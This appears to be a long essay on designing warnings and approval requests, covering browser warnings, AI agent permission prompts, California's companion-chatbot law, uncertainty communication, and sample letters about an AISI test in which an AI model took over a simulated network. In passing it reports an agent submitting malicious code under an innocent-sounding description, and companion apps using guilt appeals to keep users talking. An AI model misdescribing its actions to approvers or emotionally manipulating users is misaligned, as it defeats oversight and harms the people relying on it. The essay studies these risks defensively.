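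A new warning can attract attention just because it is new. Novelty can't fully explain the improvement, which lasted for months, but most users saw at most one certificate warning a month and had little opportunity to get used to it. Chatbot users who see a disclaimer on every answer could get used to it in an afternoon.

Showing fewer false warnings addresses the cause of habituation. In her slides *Improving SSL warnings*, Felt asks how browsers can "stop crying wolf" and lists harmless causes of certificate warnings, including a wrong clock on the user's computer, anti-virus software, and the login pages of public wifi networks. Correcting the clock removes the warning, which is better than persuading the user to read it.

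### When an agent asks for permission

An AI agent can send money, delete files or write to strangers, so its maker may have it ask the user for approval first. The browser results suggest that the number of requests will matter as much as their wording. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a week, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The user will approve harmless requests for about ten weeks, on average, before a harmful one appears. If the agent asks only about payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, it might make five requests a week. If those still include the harmful action, one request in 50 will be harmful.

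Turning back from a suspicious website is the safer choice for nearly everyone, so Chrome's designers could use a bright button to steer even people who understood nothing about certificates. The maker of an AI agent can do the same for some requests, such as an irreversible payment, where cancelling is usually safe. But for many other requests, such as which of two versions of a file to keep, neither button is safe for everyone. The user has to understand the request, and the browser studies give little reason to expect that of someone in a hurry.

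The information in an approval request also has to be reliable. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent submitted malicious code under an innocent-sounding description. A user who sees only the agent's own summary could read it carefully and still approve such a change. It would be safer for ordinary software that the agent can't alter to show the recipient, the amount or the list of files, and to block the action until the user approves it.

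Data on browser warnings can't establish how well approval requests work for AI agents, because people choose the websites they visit but delegate tasks to an agent so that they don't have to watch. A company could measure this by planting wrong actions in a test environment, such as a payment to the wrong account, and counting how many users refuse them after a day, a week and a month of use. The approval rate alone would reveal little, because 95% of users might approve a request out of carelessness or because the action is fine.

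### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

Some warnings are legally required. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must state clearly that it isn't one. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot isn't human even when a reasonable person wouldn't be misled. During continuing conversations, it must also repeat this to the minor at least every three hours, along with a reminder to take a break.

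The law also requires companies to show a warning when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many of these referrals they made. The reports will show how often companies sent the warning, but not whether users contacted the service.

Companies don't have to show the break reminder to a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every evening, or to one they believe is an adult. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports that New York also asks companies to remind users that chatbots aren't real.

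The case for such notices is that people who open up to a chatbot may forget it isn't human. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who disclosed more to companion chatbots had lower well-being, and it recommends telling users that a chatbot has no feelings and can't replace human care. An opinion article in Undark (2025) argues for frequent reminders during a conversation instead of a single notice.

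In a February 2026 journal article, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study media and health, disputed the idea that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot protects them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their view that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. Companies and legislators may assume that reminders make people less attached to chatbots, but Laestadius told The Independent that "the evidence does not currently support this idea". Campos-Castillo added that some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them.

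Interviews and users' own accounts partly support Laestadius and Campos-Castillo. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people gave these conversations emotional weight while knowing they were talking to an AI. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else to talk to. Awareness hurt at least this one person, but no reminder had caused the sadness. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo were also making an argument, not reporting an experiment, and they didn't reject reminders in every context.

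Some evidence also suggests that a chatbot's effects depend on how human it seems to the user. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which using a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. However, participants who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people. Reminders that made the chatbot seem less human might reduce these effects, but the trial didn't test this. A follow-up found that word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

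The two sides are partly discussing different users. A single notice tells people something important if they believe the chatbot is a person, but repeated reminders teach nothing to those who already know it isn't, and can help them mainly by interrupting the conversation. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Campos-Castillo and Laestadius want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. Such a study should test "take a break" and "this is not a human" separately. California puts both into one notification, so if teenagers start logging off sooner, researchers won't be able to tell which message caused the change.

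### Whom a disclaimer protects

Companies have legal reasons to warn people who don't need a warning. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's guide, suggests that companies may want to tell users they are talking to a machine even if they believe many will realise it, because users could sue. Anyone injured by a violation of the law can claim at least $1,000 per violation. WUWM illustrated its report with ChatGPT's home page, where a line at the bottom states that users agree to the terms and conditions by sending a message, which benefits OpenAI more than it helps someone with a medical question.

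Medical disclaimers have become less common, which could happen even if companies cared only about their legal position. Their terms and conditions may already give them most of the protection they want, while a disclaimer in every answer annoys customers. The hedges that Kim and colleagues tested are better evidence that a warning can serve users against the company's interests, because they raised accuracy and reduced people's desire to use the product. A company that wants to protect users also has to measure what they do after reading the warning, as Google did with Chrome, whereas a company that wants a defence in court may only need to prove that the warning was on the screen.

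Changing the product is usually better than warning users when the company can remove the danger without taking away much that people need. Even with Chrome's redesigned warning, users carried on in 38% of cases. By 2013, Chrome already blocked people from continuing to some important sites, including Google and PayPal, when their certificates failed. Those sites were unlikely to have faulty settings, so a block would stop few people wrongly. By the same reasoning, an agent that never needs to make payments shouldn't have access to a bank account, however good its confirmation screen is.

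In July 2025, California's companion chatbot bill included a duty to take reasonable steps against strategies that keep users engaged by manipulating their emotions, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025). The final law has no such duty. An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major companion apps responded to goodbyes with tactics such as appeals to guilt, and that these tactics increased engagement. A teenager in California may therefore read a reminder to take a break, say goodbye, and get a message designed to keep the conversation going. A ban on manipulation would address those messages, but it would be harder to enforce than a notice because a court would have to decide which messages are manipulative.

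Warnings remain useful when the right choice depends on something only the user knows. A chatbot asked about a medicine, for example, can explain that its answer assumes the user takes no other medication, and ask what else they take. The question serves much of the purpose of a warning, and the user has to answer it before getting the advice. Refusing every question about medicines would fail people who have no one else available to ask.

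## Writing and testing a warning that people can act on

A letter warning a bank about an AI risk has room for reasons and instructions, unlike an on-screen warning, which has to fit into a sentence or two. The letter's writer has to decide what to include, how to describe uncertainty, and what to ask the reader to do. Researchers have studied these choices in flood warnings, climate reports and health campaigns, but rarely in warnings about AI.

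### The parts of a complete warning

Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for FEMA, the US emergency management agency. They concluded that a warning's message strongly affects whether people protect themselves, and that it should cover five subjects. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* lists the same five.

| Part | Flood | AISI's April finding |
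|---|---|---|
| The danger | A wall of water 20 feet high, moving at 40 miles an hour | A model that can take over a small, weakly defended network |
| Who is exposed | People between two named streets | Organisations with old systems that an intruder could reach |
| When | The earliest hour the water could arrive | No date, but a few organisations already have the model |
| What to do | Go to ground higher than the top of City Hall | Retire old systems, limit access, keep logs |
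| Who says so | The mayor, the weather service and local scientists | AISI and the NCSC |

AISI's April post covered the danger, the source and some general precautions, but it gave no deadline and didn't explain how an organisation could tell whether it was exposed. Flood forecasters can list the streets at risk, but a bank has to inspect its own network to find out, so a warning should suggest a quick check, such as looking for software that its maker no longer updates.

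Mileti and Sorensen argued that public warnings need not be short, because people in danger want information and fill any gaps in a warning with rumours. That argument is weaker for a danger with no date, because a security chief who sees no emergency may stop reading, so it makes sense to put the request first and the evidence below it. In the Impact Assessment Card experiment, a short document also helped people make a better case.

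Readers can't observe a model's abilities as they can a rising river, so a warning about them needs four more parts:

- The conditions of the test. AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, and its results were still improving at that limit. An attacker with a bigger budget might do better.
- The safeguards in place. Readers need to know whether the tested version had the developer's safeguards and who can use it. AISI didn't mention safeguards in its April post.
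- The uncertainty, both from the small number of attempts and from the differences between the test and a real network.
- The result that would change the assessment.

The last part matters because findings about AI go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the newest models substantially exceeded the faster trend too, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or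 a single jump.

AISI also announced in April that it would test models on defended networks. A bank whose written plan said "review our plan if a model beats a defended network" would have known to review it in December, after the Zero Energy results.

### Words or numbers for probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its probability words fixed meanings, such as at least 66% for "likely" and at least 90% for "very likely". David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words expressed. According to the summary in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people's answers often didn't match the IPCC's definitions, and giving them a table of the definitions helped only slightly. They read words for high probabilities as meaning lower ones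 than the IPCC intended, and words for low probabilities as meaning higher ones.

Budescu and colleagues repeated the research in 24 countries in 2014. Readers' interpretations came closer to the IPCC's definitions when each sentence gave the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Readers probably won't look up a definition given elsewhere, and those who do might look in the wrong place. In the scales collected in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" covers 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for EFSA and 60% to 90% for NATO.

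According to *Verbal probabilities*, many organisations still prefer words to numbers, partly because a number can suggest more precision than they have. Giving a range partly addresses this, but a sender with no estimate should say so rather than invent one. AISI wrote that it was "likely" that developers would build more models with Mythos Preview's abilities, and anyone passing this on can't turn it into a percentage.

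The writer also has to explain what a number measures. The "30%" is the share of attempts that succeeded on one simulated network, but a reader could take it for the chance that an AI will break into the bank this year.

### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested the common fear that it does. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence explaining that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

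| Text | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or in its source, while the vague sentence reduced trust in both. When van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in the source. They also ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. The range made the figure seem less certain but didn't measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

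*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 figures among 10,519 people in 12 countries. A second experiment extended the result to projections of future deaths, which are more like a warning than last quarter's unemployment figures are.

Some people react badly to a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The newer experiments also mostly concern official statistics, whose authors aren't selling a product, so an AI company that gives a range might get a different response.

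Kerr and colleagues distinguish *direct* uncertainty, which is about a number, from *indirect* uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. The 7% to 65% interval around AISI's result is direct uncertainty. The lack of defenders is a source of indirect uncertainty, and these experiments didn't test how readers respond to that kind. A bank still needs to know that there were no defenders, because this affects what the bank should do far more than the interval does.

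A warning can admit uncertainty about the danger and still be definite about what people should do. Mileti and Sorensen advised officials to sound certain even when the danger is ambiguous, which seems to conflict with giving a range. Their example resolves most of the conflict, because the officials in it admit that they don't know whether there is a bomb in a skyscraper but clearly tell everyone to leave.

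### Fear and a feasible action

Kim Witte's *extended parallel process model* (1992) describes how people respond to a frightening message. They first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If the threat seems large enough, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can protect themselves try to control the danger, while those who don't may try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the sender is exaggerating.

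*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. Fear messages improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help. Messages without this assurance didn't backfire on average. These results support a mild version of Witte's theory but not the claim that fear without a feasible action does harm.

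Results varied widely between experiments. In Wong and Cappella's experiment on smoking, the fear message had an effect of −0.01 with low efficacy and 0.81 with high efficacy. In Wurtele and Maddux's experiment, which encouraged women to exercise, the message without any assurance had the largest effect of the four versions. That experiment had only 40 people per comparison, so the average across many studies is a better guide.

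Most of this research measured what people thought or intended. An earlier, stricter analysis found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

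Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear messages worked better for actions people take once than for those they must repeat. A bank is probably more likely to retire one old server after an alarming letter than to start installing every patch within a day. The sender can use the letter to ask the bank to retire the server now, but faster patching needs a permanent rule and someone to enforce it.

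### Experiments on messages about AI risk

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI already causes. Their article, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describes three experiments in the United States and Britain from February to June 2024. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none.

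The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely whichever headlines they saw. The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10, narrowly missing statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, they raised that rating by 0.11 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

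These ratings are a weak test of distraction, because people could rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on institutions as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. A better experiment would have officials read the headlines and then divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of danger.

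No published experiment seems to compare a demonstration of a dangerous AI ability with a statistic about it. The Engagious dial tests can't isolate this difference because the firm changed several parts of its script at once. In health communication, a 2015 meta-analysis by Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on intentions. If the same is true for AI, a warning should include both statistics and stories.

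Even a genuine demonstration can mislead viewers. Mythos Preview took over the simulated network in three of ten attempts, but a video of one takeover would leave out the seven failures. An experiment should therefore show some participants the video, some the success rate and some both, and check whether they can tell how often the attack worked.

### The Challenger charts

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger is a famous test of whether better presentation can make people heed a warning. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. The next morning's forecast was below freezing. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after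 launch, killing all seven people on board.

Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, blamed the engineers' 13 charts in *Visual Explanations* (1997). None of them plotted temperature against O-ring damage for all the earlier flights. A viewer could see damage on flights at both 53°F and 75°F and conclude that temperature didn't matter. Tufte drew a chart that included the undamaged flights and put the forecast temperature far to the left of them all. He thought nobody would have dared to launch after seeing it.

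The presidential commission that investigated the accident had already described the pattern. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The undamaged flights are essential to this comparison, as the seven failed attempts are to AISI's result.

In *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), Wade Robison, Roger Boisjoly and colleagues replied that Tufte's chart measured the wrong thing, because it combined several kinds of damage while the engineers were worried about gas getting past the seals. They also said it mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, and used temperatures the engineers didn't have that night. Boisjoly had been one of those engineers, so he was defending his own work, but readers can check these objections without trusting him.

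Tufte was right that comparing all the flights would have strengthened the case against launching. But the managers had received and understood a clear recommendation with a specific temperature. NASA's Lawrence Mulloy objected that Thiokol seemed to want him to wait until April. The engineers felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally a contractor had to prove it was safe. A better chart might have met that demand, but it wouldn't have removed the pressure to launch.

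The commission also found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know Thiokol's engineers had objected. It thought they would probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts, so passing on even the flawed charts might have saved the crew. For a finding about AI, this means naming the person who must decide and giving the evaluator a way to reach them directly.

### Three versions of the April finding

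The three example letters below use only what AISI reported in April 2026. The deadlines are invented, and the sender could be the NCSC.

For a bank's security chief:

> Please check by 29 May whether an intruder inside your network could reach your payment systems, and retire or isolate any system along that route that no longer receives security updates. An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, can take over a small, weakly defended company network if someone gives it access and tells it to attack. In a test by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate in this test could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI has not estimated the chance of an attack on your bank. The simulated network had no defenders and lacked security tools that companies often have, and we don't know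 whether the model could get past yours. Please also run a practice intrusion at night and record how long your staff take to notice it. Only organisations that Anthropic has selected can use the model. AISI thinks other models will probably match it but has not said when. We will write again when AISI has tested a defended network, and by 31 July in any case.

The letter opens with a task because a busy reader may not finish it. The deadline replaces the arrival time that a flood warning would have. Both are one-time tasks that the bank can complete, and the practice intrusion tests what AISI's test left out. The letter reports all ten attempts and gives the uncertainty as a range, but it uses the word "likely" because AISI published no number. It doesn't mention safeguards because AISI hadn't described them. A real sender should ask AISI about them before sending the letter.

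For a minister:

> We recommend that you ask the regulators of essential services to report by 30 June how many organisations still depend on computer systems that no longer receive security updates. In a government test, an AI model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done this before. The network had no defenders, so the test doesn't show that AI can break into a major bank. The developer has restricted access to the model, but AISI thinks it likely that others will match it. AISI will test defended networks next. If a model succeeds there, or if anyone can download a model this capable, we will ask you to consider compulsory deadlines for replacing systems that no longer receive security updates. In public, you could say: "An AI system has taken over a small, poorly defended network in a government test. We don't yet know whether one could beat a well-defended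 network, and we are testing that next."

A minister can get regulators to find out how many banks have the problem, but can't repair a bank's server. The letter leaves out the 7% to 65% interval because the request would be the same at 7% as at 65%. It also describes the next decision, and the sentences for public use keep the main qualification.

For a member of the public:

> Turn on automatic updates for your phone and computer today, and two-step login for your email and bank accounts. For most people this takes a few minutes. Criminals may in future use AI to break into organisations with weak security. An AI model has done this in a government test, on a practice network that nobody was defending. The public can't use that model. You don't need to move your money or stop using AI chatbots. Your bank is responsible for protecting its own network.

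This version leaves out test scores because they wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. It gives two easy steps that people take once, then rules out two pointless reactions. Mileti and Sorensen recommended telling people who are safe that they are safe, and why, because they will hear the warning too.

The NCSC recommends these steps all year, so adding a sentence about AI to that routine advice may be better than sending everyone a special warning.

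### A test with a comparison group

A sender can test the letter to security chiefs when the next finding arrives. The test should measure separately whether recipients understand the letter, intend to act on it, and then act, because a letter can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

1. Ask about ten security chiefs to read a draft and explain it in their own words. Rewrite whatever they misunderstand.
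2. Recruit 900 financial firms and randomly divide them into three equal groups. Send the first group the new letter and the second a general letter in the style of the ministers' one from April. The third gets nothing until the test is over.
3. After a week, survey a random half of each group. To measure comprehension, ask whether the simulated network had defenders and what "3 of 10" refers to. Then describe an unfamiliar company and ask whether the result applies to it.
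4. In the same survey, ask what the firm intends to do and by when. The other half of each group gets no survey, because asking people about their plans can prompt them to act.
5. After 90 days, send inspectors who don't know which letter a firm received. They check whether old systems are still connected and look for records of a practice intrusion. They also note unhelpful reactions, such as forbidding staff to draft emails with Claude.
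6. Compare all the firms in each group, including those that never opened the letter. Leaving them out would hide a failure to get the reader's attention.

With 300 firms in each group, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in action from 20% to 30%. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Group | Understood the finding | Intended to act | Acted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
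| No letter | 15% | 20% | 12% |
| General letter | 35% | 55% | 14% |
| New letter | 70% | 60% | 22% |

A survey of intentions alone would make the two letters look almost equally good. The inspections show that the general letter led to many promises but hardly any repairs, since its two-point advantage over no letter could easily be due to chance. Of the firms sent the new letter, 22% acted, but 12% of firms acted without any letter, so the new letter's uptake is 10 percentage points.

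Withholding a letter for 90 days is acceptable only if the danger is not urgent. If attackers are already using the model, the sender should write to every firm immediately and randomise only which version of the letter each one gets. That test would still show which version works better, but not how many firms would have acted without a letter.
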